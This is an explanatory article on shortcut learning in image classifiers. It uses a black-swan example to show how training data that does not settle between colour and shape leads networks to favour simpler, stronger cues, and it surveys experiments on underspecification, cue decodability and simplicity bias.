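# How an image classifier labels a black swan: conflicting cues, feature bias and shortcut learning

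## Why do the training pictures not settle the label of a black swan?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "swan" or "dog". Engineers collect pictures that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers agree with those labels, so nobody writes out the rule that leads from picture to label. Engineers hope the program will then label new pictures correctly too, which researchers call generalisation.

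The training pictures do not settle the label of a black swan if two properties predict their labels equally well. Suppose that every swan in the collection is white and every dog is black. Colour and shape are then both cues, which are properties that predict the label without error. A classifier could sort by colour (the colour rule) or by shape (the shape rule) and get every training picture right either way. In a photograph of a black swan, however, the colour points to "dog" and the shape to "swan". A picture whose cues point to different labels is called a conflict image.

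Swans and dogs are only an example. Cues often occur together in real photographs, as cows and grass do, and researchers study what classifiers do when one cue appears without the other, under headings like "shortcut learning" and "feature bias".

### Four rules that fit

With two colours and two shapes there are four kinds of picture, and the training collection contains two of them.

| | Swan shape | Dog shape |
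|---|---|---|
| White | in training, label "swan" | not in training |
| Black | not in training | in training, label "dog" |

A rule must give one of two labels to each of the four kinds of picture. The training labels determine the answer for two kinds. Each of the other two could get either label, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the training pictures.

| Rule | White swan | Black dog | Black swan | White dog |
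|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | swan | dog | dog | swan |
| Shape rule | swan | dog | swan | dog |
| "Swan" only if both white and swan-shaped | swan | dog | dog | dog |
| "Swan" if either white or swan-shaped | swan | dog | swan | swan |

All four label every white swan and every black dog correctly, so their training error is zero. The last two fit the pictures just as well as the first two, though they look more contrived.

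*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that if there are *n* possible inputs and *k* labels, and the learner has the correct label for *m* of the inputs, then *k*^(*n*−*m*) rules fit the data. At any input outside the training data, those rules split equally among the labels, with *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) rules for each label. Here *n* is 4, *k* is 2 and *m* is 2, so four rules fit, and two of them label a black swan "swan".

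Adding a million more white swans would leave *m* at 2, because their cell already has a label. One labelled black swan would eliminate the colour rule and the "both" rule, but a labelled white dog would also be needed to leave only the shape rule. Real photographs also differ in pose, background, lighting and much else, so vastly more than two cells have no label, and the number of fitting rules grows exponentially with the number of unlabelled cells.

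### What training does

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. For each label the network computes a score, or logit, and the label with the highest score is its answer. A standard formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

*p*(swan) = e^*z*(swan) / (e^*z*(swan) + e^*z*(dog))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 3 for "swan" gives about 95%.

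The cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how wrong the network is during training. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over the training pictures. A picture's loss is 0.69 if that probability is 50% and 0.05 if it is 95%. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

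The loss depends only on the scores for the training pictures. If one network classifies by colour and another by shape, but both produce the same scores for white swans and black dogs, their losses are identical.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, with the same weights at every position, and combines local patterns into larger ones layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and computes, at each layer, how much each patch should use information from every other patch. Researchers commonly train and compare both on ImageNet, a public collection whose usual version has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand categories.

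### The preference that the learner brings

A trained network still labels a black swan, so its inductive bias must determine which of the four rules it follows. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one rule rather than another that fits the training data equally well. Gordon and DesJardins, in a 1995 survey, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

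A learner without bias learns nothing about new cases. For example, a learner might start with equal credence in all 2^4 = 16 ways of labelling the four kinds of picture. The training pictures of white swans and black dogs rule out twelve of them. Of the remaining four, two label the black swan "swan" and two label it "dog", so the learner's estimate is one half, the same as before training. Ebtekar and colleagues make this argument for any number of inputs and labels. They also extend it to a learner that randomly draws rules that fit the training examples and checks them on further examples. This learner will eventually find a rule that passes the check, but it will still be at chance on every input outside the training and check examples.

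A preference for simple rules does not settle the label either. Ebtekar and colleagues test this preference on a small puzzle. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18, and it gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Almost anyone would guess that it gives 0 for 0, from the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*. But the rule *x* + (*x*−4)(*x*−8)(*x*−11), with arithmetic that wraps round after 18, matches the same three observations and gives 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion functions match them. Choosing from a small family of functions, as learning theorists recommend, does not decide between the two rules, because each belongs to a family of exactly 361. Which rule counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the rules. This matters for colour and shape because a cue that is simple to name in English may take a long calculation to extract from pixels.

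A learner cannot get its first preference from past experience either. Even if shape was the better guide on a hundred earlier problems, expecting the same on the next one is also generalising from examples, so the same counting argument applies, with problems in place of pictures.

Results of this kind are usually called *no free lunch* theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that they do not make general-purpose learning hopeless, as people sometimes conclude. How much the theorems matter in practice depends on which problems the world actually contains, and real problems share a great deal of structure that suits the biases of neural networks. This seems right, and it explains why networks do so well on ordinary photographs. But it does not settle the label of a black swan, because a bias can suit a whole class of problems and still go wrong on unusual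 pictures. The paper itself distinguishes failure on a whole class of problems from failure on unusual pictures.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) list four sources of a neural network's bias: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. Mitchell's narrower definition would exclude the data, since it defines bias as what the learner adds to them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. As in the swan problem, two cues, here location and shape, predicted the label equally well in training. The network learned location, and its performance fell to random guessing when the test pictures no longer tied location to category.

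That network was fully connected, meaning it has separate weights for every position in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights everywhere, could not have learned the same rule because of its design. So the same training pictures can lead to different rules in different architectures. They also warn that how architecture and training method interact is poorly understood, and that strong claims are possible only for simple cases.

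### Why a test set does not help

To check a classifier with low training error, engineers normally shuffle the labelled pictures before training, set some aside, and measure accuracy on those afterwards. Statisticians call this test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) because its pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, in the same proportions.

A test set drawn from the same swan collection can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training pictures, but it cannot separate the four rules. It again contains only white swans and black dogs, so every rule in the table scores 100%. Expected error is the sum, over all kinds of picture, of each kind's frequency times the error rate on it. Black swans have a frequency of zero here, so errors on them add nothing to the sum. Even if one picture in a thousand were a black swan, the colour rule would lose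 only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy by mislabelling them.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named this situation underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The paper's simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the average length of an infection. Early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with infections of ten days gives 0.2, and so does 0.7 per day with infections of two days. Parameter pairs that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

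Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. On the standard test pictures the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers also tested the networks on heavily degraded versions of those pictures. With coarse pixelation, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times the spread on clean pictures. With brightness changes, the spread was only about 0.3 points. A network's rank on the clean pictures gave little or no indication of its rank on the degraded ones.

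They also counted how often two of the copies disagreed. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, a pair gave different labels to 50.9% of the pictures, compared with 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same categories. Larger networks that had first trained on a much bigger collection disagreed less, but still more often on ObjectNet (25.3%) than on the ordinary pictures (9.4%). More worryingly, ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, different only in the random start of their final training stage, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

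*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) later reached a similar result, estimating that accuracy across repeated ImageNet runs has a standard deviation of only 0.034 percentage points on the main distribution but sometimes differs significantly on shifted test sets.

None of these tests sets one cue against another as a black swan does, and the networks do badly on some of them, so we can't infer from the numbers that networks would disagree about how to label the swan. If the inductive bias is strong, every copy may settle on the same cue. The experiments do show that equal accuracy on the usual test is not evidence of equal behaviour elsewhere.

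D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish cases where the wrong cue improves accuracy in training from cases where the right cue would be just as accurate. One skin-cancer classifier, an example of the first kind, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A network that ignored the ink would have lost useful information about the label. The swan collection is an example of the second kind. Its shape rule is as accurate as its colour rule, so a classifier that fails to learn the shape rule gains no accuracy as a result.

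### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. They sort all decision rules into nested sets:

1. All possible rules, useless ones included, such as answering "swan" to everything.
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some fit only those, like a rule that stores each training photograph and guesses on the rest, and this failure is overfitting.
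3. Rules that also do well on an i.i.d. test set. The colour rule and the shape rule are both here.
4. The intended solution, which continues to work when conditions change.

The colour rule reaches the third set but no further, so it is a shortcut. Exposing it requires out-of-distribution pictures, which differ systematically from the training collection. The choice of pictures matters because a test with only black swans would not expose the "swan if either" rule, which fails only when the test includes a white dog.

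The best-known real case involves animals and their backgrounds. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how a commercial labelling service labelled photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow".

The main experiment by Beery and colleagues provides stronger evidence than a few photographs. They used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, so the background at each site hardly changes. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. The share of wrong labels rose from 19.06% at the familiar sites to 41.04% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar overall.

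When the researchers trained and tested on crops of the animals, with most of the scenery removed, the error at new sites fell to 19.56%, which suggests that the surroundings mattered. But the error at familiar sites also fell, to 8.14%, so the error at new sites was still more than twice as high. Crops keep some background, and the lighting also changes with the site. The experiment shows a failure to generalise to new places, and the background is one likely cause among several.

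Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field has no single formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers define it by failure under changed conditions, as above, others by a non-causal link between feature and label, and others by fragility under tiny deliberate changes to the input. Li, Gai and Zhang propose comparing two features using pairs of pictures that differ in one feature and agree in the other. For each pair, they check whether the network gives both pictures the same label and whether it should. The resulting score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the network wrongly relies on the first feature rather than the second. If colour is the first feature, shape is the second, and the four kinds of picture appear in equal numbers, the colour rule scores 1, the shape rule scores 0, and each of the two mixed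 rules scores 0.5.

Li and colleagues also define a core feature, the feature on which the label should depend. Two pictures share the value of a core feature exactly when they share the correct label. If the only possible pictures are of white swans and black dogs, both colour and shape qualify. Colour stops being a core feature only when someone adds a black swan to the set of possible pictures and specifies that its correct label is "swan".

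Somebody has to decide whether the classifier should label animals by kind or by colour. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people often have clear expectations about it. "Swan" is the right answer for a black swan because people name animals by their kind and not by their colour. The training data do not contain this convention, only pictures that each have one of two labels, and the network represents "swan" only as the first of two output positions. If the engineers renamed the labels "light animal" and "dark animal" and changed nothing else, training would use the same numbers and produce the same network, but the colour rule would now be the intended one.

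## Which cue wins when colour and shape predict the label equally well?

Colour wins in the two experiments closest to the swan problem. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained deep neural networks (DNNs) on coloured shapes whose colour and shape each predicted the label, then tested them on images where the two cues conflicted. The networks almost always chose the label that matched the colour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that after similar training, colour was much easier than shape to decode from the networks' internal activations.

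Colour does not win in every kind of picture, though. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, made shape beat colour by changing how many pixels each of them took up. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.)

### A card-sorting test for networks

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to test how easily people can switch between sorting rules. The cards show coloured shapes, so the pile a card belongs on depends on whether the person sorts by colour or by shape. Scimeca and colleagues adapted the idea for networks. Each network learns a rule, or a mixture of rules, in training and doesn't switch during the test, which the researchers use to find out what it learned.

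Scimeca and colleagues describe each picture by *K* cues, each with *L* possible values numbered from 1 to *L*. In the training pictures the numbers always agree, so a picture with value 2 for one cue has value 2 for every other cue and the label 2. They call this a diagonal training set because the pictures would fill only the diagonal of a grid of all the combinations. The swan collection is the smallest case, with two cues and two values for each.

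The test pictures cover all combinations of cues equally. Suppose label 1 goes with small objects, label 2 with triangles and label 3 with blue objects. Given a small blue triangle, a network will output 1 if it relies on size, 2 if it relies on shape and 3 if it relies on colour.

Every cue has the same number of values, and every label is equally common. Otherwise a network might rely on one cue only because it works well on the most common label.

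The researchers score the same set of answers once for each cue, as if that cue were the correct label throughout. The score for cue *k* is

acc_*k*(*f*) = (1 / *L*^*K*) × Σ Pr[ *f*(*X*_(*i*₁, …, *i*_*K*)) = *i*_*k* ]

Here *f* is the trained network, *X*_(*i*₁, …, *i*_*K*) is a picture whose cues have the values *i*₁ to *i*_*K*, and the sum runs over all *L*^*K* combinations. Pr is the share of pictures with a given combination that *f* labels *i*_*k*. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because two small blue triangles may differ in other ways, such as position.

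The four rules that fit the white swans and black dogs would get these scores:

| Rule | Colour score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 100% | 50% |
| Shape rule | 50% | 100% |
| "Swan" only if both white and swan-shaped | 75% | 75% |
| "Swan" if either white or swan-shaped | 75% | 75% |

The scores distinguish the colour rule from the shape rule, which ordinary test accuracy could not do, but they don't distinguish the two mixed rules from each other. Telling those apart requires looking at the answers for black swans and white dogs separately.

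A network that follows one cue perfectly still scores 1/*L* on each of the others. For example, with three colours and three shapes, a network that sorts by colour gives every object of colour 1 the label 1. A third of those objects also have shape 1, so a third of the answers match the shape by coincidence. The same is true of colours 2 and 3, so the network scores 33.3% on shape even though shape has no influence on its answers. Random guessing would also give 33.3%, so a low score on shape is hard to interpret without a high score on another cue.

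A network therefore cannot score well on every cue. If its colour score is 95%, only 5% of its answers go against colour, so no other cue can score more than 33.3 + 5 = 38.3%.

### Colour came first in all three networks

For the first set of tests, Scimeca and colleagues added colour to DSprites, a collection of simple white figures on a black background. Its three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 1,024 positions make 737,280 pictures, or 2,949,120 in four colours. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels. A square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so the researchers gave both versions the same orientation label.

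In the training pictures, colour, shape, size and orientation always vary together, and each has three values. The pictures therefore contain only three of the 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. A rule could give each of the other 78 any of three labels, so about 10³⁷ rules fit the training pictures, and most of them follow no single cue.

The researchers trained three kinds of network: a fully connected network with five hidden layers, which the paper calls a feed-forward network; ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network; and a small vision transformer. They trained each one ten times from different random starting weights.

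Colour scored close to 100% in all three networks. In the feed-forward network and the vision transformer, the scores for shape, size and orientation fell to 33.3%, the value the formula gives for a network that sorts only by colour. ResNet20 also relied somewhat on size, then shape, then orientation, so it must have given some pictures labels that didn't match their colour.

The results varied little between the ten starting points. When the cues conflicted, every copy relied on the same one, as one would expect from a strong inductive bias. D'Amour and colleagues' work on ImageNet networks had left open whether this would happen, because none of their tests set one cue against another. The bias appeared in three very different architectures, so Scimeca and colleagues concluded that it depends on the cues rather than the architecture, and they attribute it to the complexity of each cue.

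When the researchers no longer tied colour to the label, the networks relied on size rather than shape, and the order of the remaining cues stayed the same. Converting all the swan classifier's photographs to a uniform grey therefore might not be enough to make it learn to use shape. If the dogs happened to fill more of the frame than the swans, it could classify by size.

The coloured figures make colour an easy cue to use. Each figure has one flat colour against a black background. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network needs only one pixel of that colour to identify the figure. In a photograph, by contrast, a white swan may look grey or yellow depending on the light, and a black dog may have white clouds behind it.

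Scimeca and colleagues therefore repeated the test on photographs from UTKFace, a collection of 33,488 faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They tied the three cues together using two values of each, so the floor was 50% instead of 33.3%. All three networks followed ethnicity most, then gender, then age. When ethnicity was left out, they followed gender most. The researchers point out that this bias could do harm. If the older people in a training set mostly belong to one ethnic group, a network trained to predict age may learn ethnicity instead.

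No cue dominated for the faces as colour had for the figures. The networks labelled the diagonal pictures almost perfectly, yet none of the scores for ethnicity, gender and age was high enough to explain this. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used another cue, which nobody had labelled. Combining the three known cues could produce similar scores. For example, a network that took a majority vote of the three would label every diagonal picture correctly and score 75% on each cue. The three scores alone do not show which explanation is correct.

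An earlier experiment had a similar result to the one with coloured figures. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that a network favoured a low-level cue over a more abstract one when both were equally present. When the researchers added false patterns to the low-level cue, the network began to use the abstract one too. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) reuses the card-sorting design to train and test groups of networks.

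### Colour is also easier to read inside the network

Hermann and Lampinen studied what a network's activations contain after training with two cues that predict the label equally well. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes from a picture and passes to the next layer.

The dataset contained 100,000 drawn pictures, 100 for each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. The 100 versions differed in the position and rotation of the shape and in the rotation of the texture. A square of 10 by 10 pixels was enough to tell the textures apart, while the shapes were up to 128 pixels across.

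From these, Hermann and Lampinen chose training sets of 4,900 pictures, with seven values of each feature. In one set, shape and colour always went together; for example, all the triangles might be red and all the trapezoids orange. Texture varied freely, so it carried no information about the label. In another set, shape and texture went together and colour varied freely. The researchers trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the early design AlexNet, on these sets.

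They then froze the trained network and used a decoder to try to read each feature from the network's activations. A decoder is a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. A feature's decodability is how often its decoder is right. With seven possible answers, random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

The decoder used a separate set of pictures in which shape, colour and texture varied independently. If every triangle had still been red, the decoder could have identified triangles by colour alone, and the network would have seemed to retain shape information even if it had lost it.

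When AlexNet was trained on images whose shape and colour both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the network, and shape considerably less so. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was much more decodable than texture. The order was the same in ResNet-50. Hermann and Lampinen did not test colour directly against texture, so the ranking of colour above texture is inferred from the other two pairs.

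Untrained networks with random starting weights showed the same order, with colour the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet. Hermann and Lampinen therefore suggest examining an untrained network to predict, with little computation, which features it will use once trained. Two pairs of cues are not much evidence for a general rule, but the idea is easy to check on other pairs.

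Training can make the losing cue harder to decode than it was before training. After AlexNet was trained on thousands of pictures in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly, shape was less decodable from two of its upper layers than it had been with random weights. Texture also fell below its untrained level in one layer when it lost to shape.

### Representing a cue and using it

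Decodability measures whether a network represents a cue, while the card-sorting scores measure whether it uses that cue to choose a label. A network must represent a cue to use it, but it can also represent cues that don't affect its choice of label.

The difference is easy to see in a very small network. Suppose its last layer receives two numbers, one for colour (+1 for white, −1 for black) and one for shape (+1 for a swan, −1 for a dog). Suppose it computes the lead of "swan" over "dog" as

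3 × colour + 0.5 × shape

A white swan gets a lead of 3.5, which is a probability of 97% for "swan". A black swan gets −3 + 0.5 = −2.5, a probability of about 8%, so the network labels it "dog". It also labels a white dog "swan", because colour outweighs shape. On the card-sorting test, this network would score 100% on colour and 50% on shape, the same as a pure colour rule, even though a decoder could read the shape from the second number without error.

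Shape also has a small effect in this network. Without it, the probability of "swan" for a white swan would be 95% instead of 97%. The conflict test does not detect this contribution because it records only the label. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) similarly argues that tests of shape against texture show which cue dominates when the two disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network that labels images by texture may still represent shape in its intermediate layers.

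The results of Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, clearly separate the representation of a cue from its use, although the researchers intended to test something else. They filled the strokes of handwritten digits with textures and passed the pictures through ten fixed systems, including well-known trained networks, networks with random weights and, as a baseline, the raw pixels. They trained only a simple classifier on top to name the digit.

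When the textures in the training pictures were unrelated to the digits, the classifier named 58.9% of the digits correctly on conflict images, averaged over the ten systems. When each digit had its own texture in training, it named only 0.5% correctly and followed the texture 97.5% of the time. The systems supplied the same kind of information about the digits in both cases, but in the second the classifier had learned to go by the texture, which was enough to get 98.7% of the matching test pictures right.

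This limits what one can conclude from Hermann and Lampinen. They did not test how their networks label a picture that combines the shape of one category with the colour of another, so the high decodability of colour makes the colour rule likely but does not establish it. Scimeca and colleagues did test the labels, but their scores do not measure whether the networks that ignored shape still contained information about it. The two experiments also used different pictures and mostly different architectures, so one cannot combine their results to conclude that shape disappeared from the networks that sorted by colour.

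If a classifier labels black swans as dogs, the fix depends on how well the network still represents shape. If it represents shape well, retraining its last layer on better pictures may be enough. If training has removed much of the shape information, the earlier layers will have to change as well.

### When shape beats colour

Wolff and Wolff argue that convolutional networks rely on a cue because it has a strong signal and little noise, not because it is a colour cue. An apparent preference for one type of cue, they say, may come from an experiment that does not control for both signal and noise.

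The researchers began with ten features: three shapes (a triangle, a square and a plus sign), four coloured circles and three textures. Each class in their training sets was a pair of these features, shown together on a black background. For instance, every picture in one class might contain a plus sign and a banded texture, and every picture in another a blue circle and a square. Ten features make 45 pairs, which they divided into nine training sets of five classes, so that every feature occurred in exactly one class per set.

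The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on each set. They then showed it pictures that paired features it had not seen together. For example, if a picture contained the plus sign from one class and the blue circle from another, and the network chose the plus sign's class, that counted in favour of the plus sign. A feature's preference score is the number of times the network chose its class divided by the number of times the feature appeared. The researchers averaged the scores over five training runs.

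The number of pixels a feature covered mattered most. One shape, one colour and one texture were large, another of each was small, and the rest were in between. The network favoured the large features and neglected the small ones, whatever their type. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the large and small sizes, the preferences reversed. The researchers found no preference for colour, shape or texture when the features covered equal numbers of pixels.

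They also tested three kinds of noise while holding the pixel counts constant:

- *Deviation.* When the hue of the blue circle varied from picture to picture, the network relied on it less.
- *Overlap.* When the researchers shifted the blue circle's hue towards that of the green circle, both circles lost preference.
- *Predictivity.* When the blue circle was missing from some of the pictures in its class, its preference fell.

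The preference changed roughly linearly in each case. Wolff and Wolff sum this up as preference = signal − noise, where signal is the pixel count and noise combines the other three factors. The formula has no common unit for pixels and hues, so it can predict which way a change will shift the network's preference but not which of two given cues the network will prefer.

One of their own experiments shows why this is a problem. Earlier researchers had added a single pixel, whose position indicated the digit, to each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on these pictures fell from 100% accuracy to 13% when the pixel was absent from the test. The network had relied on the one pixel rather than the digit itself, which is the opposite of what the pixel counts would suggest.

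Wolff and Wolff attribute this to noise, since people write the same digit in many ways but the extra pixel never varied. To test this, they trained new networks on digits that were all close to the average for their class. Once they had removed enough variation, the networks recognised digits without the pixel fairly well and could no longer label pictures that contained only the pixel. At intermediate levels of variation, the networks did well with both cues present but poorly with either one alone. This seems to be good evidence that noise matters, and it means that pixel count can be a poor guide to which cue wins if one is much noisier than the other.

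It is less certain how far this applies to Scimeca's coloured figures. Wolff and Wolff compared separate objects, such as a plus sign next to a blue circle, and could enlarge one without the other, but the colour and shape of a single figure are harder to separate. Colour fills the whole figure, while most of the information about shape is in the outline. Doubling the figure's width and height makes the coloured area four times as large but the outline only twice as long. On this account, colour had the stronger signal in Scimeca's pictures, and the near-100% scores do not show that networks would favour colour if the signals were equal.

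The black swan case looks similar. The colour rule is favoured because plumage covers most of the bird and the outline changes whenever the neck turns. Shape might win if the swans and dogs were all the same grey and the only colour difference was in a small tag on the leg. But this extrapolates from circles and plus signs to photographs, where light and shadow make colour vary too.

The test pictures can also change the result. Wolff and Wolff tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on well-known conflict images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Of the answers that matched either cue, 21.4% followed shape. For the same network, the figure rose to 66.3% when the researchers masked the texture in the background, and to 87.7% when they also halved the size of the object.

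Older evidence from a different kind of test shows shape beating colour. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with models that learn a new category from one example. Researchers showed such a model one picture together with two others, one with the same shape and one with the same colour, and the model matched the pictures by shape. These models had already learned from other pictures, in which colour may have been a poor guide to the category, so their choice doesn't show what a network trained from scratch on white swans and black dogs would do.

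Hosseini and colleagues doubted that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for shape. They tested networks on photographic negatives, which keep the shapes but reverse the brightness. In a negative, a white swan becomes black, and its background changes too. Networks with similar accuracy on the original pictures differed widely in accuracy on the negatives.

### Textures and patches in place of colour

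More recent experiments have used the same kind of redundant training with other cues. Park and colleagues set shape against texture, both in the fixed systems and in whole networks they trained. They trained some of these networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They laid a faint texture over each photograph, using a different one for each category. When the texture predicted the category perfectly in training, the networks labelled every conflict image by its texture.

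In that experiment, the researchers added the same texture to every image in a category, while the birds and lorries in the photographs varied a great deal. The result fits Wolff and Wolff's finding about noise, but it does not show that textures in ordinary photographs would win so completely.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to the pictures in four standard image datasets (two of digits, one of clothing, and CIFAR-10), with the patch's position depending on the category. All their networks did almost perfectly on test pictures with the patch and much worse on pictures without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy, fully connected networks less, and convolutional networks the least. Higher learning rates, which mean larger changes to the weights at each step, made the networks depend more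 on the patch.

This test removes a cue, so it measures something slightly different from a test with a black swan, where the cues conflict. The convolutional networks' advantage may also be specific to the patch. The patch's only information was its position, and the design of convolutional networks makes position hard to use, as Geirhos and colleagues noted of their stars and moons.

Park and colleagues found no such advantage for convolution. With simple drawn shapes and a highly predictive texture, their small convolutional network followed texture on 87.9% of the conflict images and their small vision transformer on 93.7%. With textured digits, the convolutional network relied more on texture. After training with perfectly predictive textures, a tiny convolutional network followed texture 90.1% of the time and named the digit 3.2% of the time. A tiny network based on attention, the mechanism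 that vision transformers use to combine patches, followed texture 40.1% of the time and named the digit 48.0% of the time after the same training.

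## Why does the simpler cue tend to win, and when does more data change that?

A network can implement the same rule with many different settings of its weights, so the colour rule and the shape rule each correspond to a region of possible settings. If the colour region is far larger, a search that stops at any setting that fits the white swans and black dogs will probably stop there. This is one explanation of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions rather than complex ones.

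A toy calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a network's weights take up 100 bits. The network follows the colour rule whenever ten particular bits have the right values, but the shape rule needs twenty. Then one setting in 2^10 = 1,024 gives the colour rule, and one in 2^20, or about a million, gives the shape rule. Picking settings at random would give the colour rule 1,024 times as often as the shape rule, and each further bit the shape rule needed would double that ratio.

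### Random weights mostly give simple functions

Testing this argument requires a definition of "simple". One measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because the program would have to contain nearly all of them. No general method can compute this length exactly, so researchers estimate it, for instance by measuring how much a file-compression program can shrink the object.

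Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a bound from earlier work on input-output maps to neural networks:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

*P*(*f*) is the probability that randomly chosen weights produce the function *f*, and *K*(*f*) is the estimated complexity of *f*. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, making a function 20 bits more complex lowers the upper limit on its probability by a factor of about a million. The bound holds only under some conditions, including that the map from weights to functions is simple to describe and that many weight settings give the same function.

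The researchers tested the idea on a network small enough to study by brute force, with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 such lists, about 3 × 10^38. When the network's weights were set at random, some functions came up repeatedly, and all the frequent ones were simple. If every function were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. A curve fitted to the frequencies suggested that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude. A four-layer convolutional network with random weights showed a similar pattern when it labelled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

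The bound sets only an upper limit on how common a function can be, so complex functions must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too. Valle Pérez and colleagues also say that the theory shows what form a bias would take if there is one, but does not prove that networks are biased. The evidence that the bias exists comes from their experiments.

The bound also doesn't cover gradient descent, which doesn't draw weights at random and could in principle keep finding a small region while missing a huge one. To apply the bound to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training samples the weight settings with zero training error more or less uniformly. They checked this on the small network with two variants of gradient descent (plain gradient descent never reached zero error on the task). The probability that training found a given function was close to its probability under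 an approximation to random sampling, with some scatter. They call this result promising but say it needs much more work.

Later evidence mostly supports the assumption. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the two probabilities for several standard networks and datasets and found that they correlated well, with smaller differences that depended on the training method. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates each step from a small random batch of examples.) *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which search methods that don't use gradients also favoured simple solutions, as one would expect if abundance were the cause.

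But gradient descent can itself favour simple functions. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) analyses networks whose weights start very small. In one of its experiments, nearly all of a network's 4,096 hidden units ended up aligned with four directions, so the network behaved much like one with four units. The paper explains this by how the weights grow during training, not by counting settings. Both mechanisms favour simple functions, so a network's use of colour is not evidence for one over the other.

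### Colour needs the smallest network

Scimeca and colleagues used the abundance argument to explain why their networks sorted coloured figures by colour. They estimated the complexity of each cue by training versions of ResNet20 with fewer and fewer channels to find the smallest one that could learn to label the figures by that cue with less than 1% training error. The smallest network that could do this for colour had about 1,200 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). Even the largest network they tried, which had 273,000, could not learn orientation to that accuracy.

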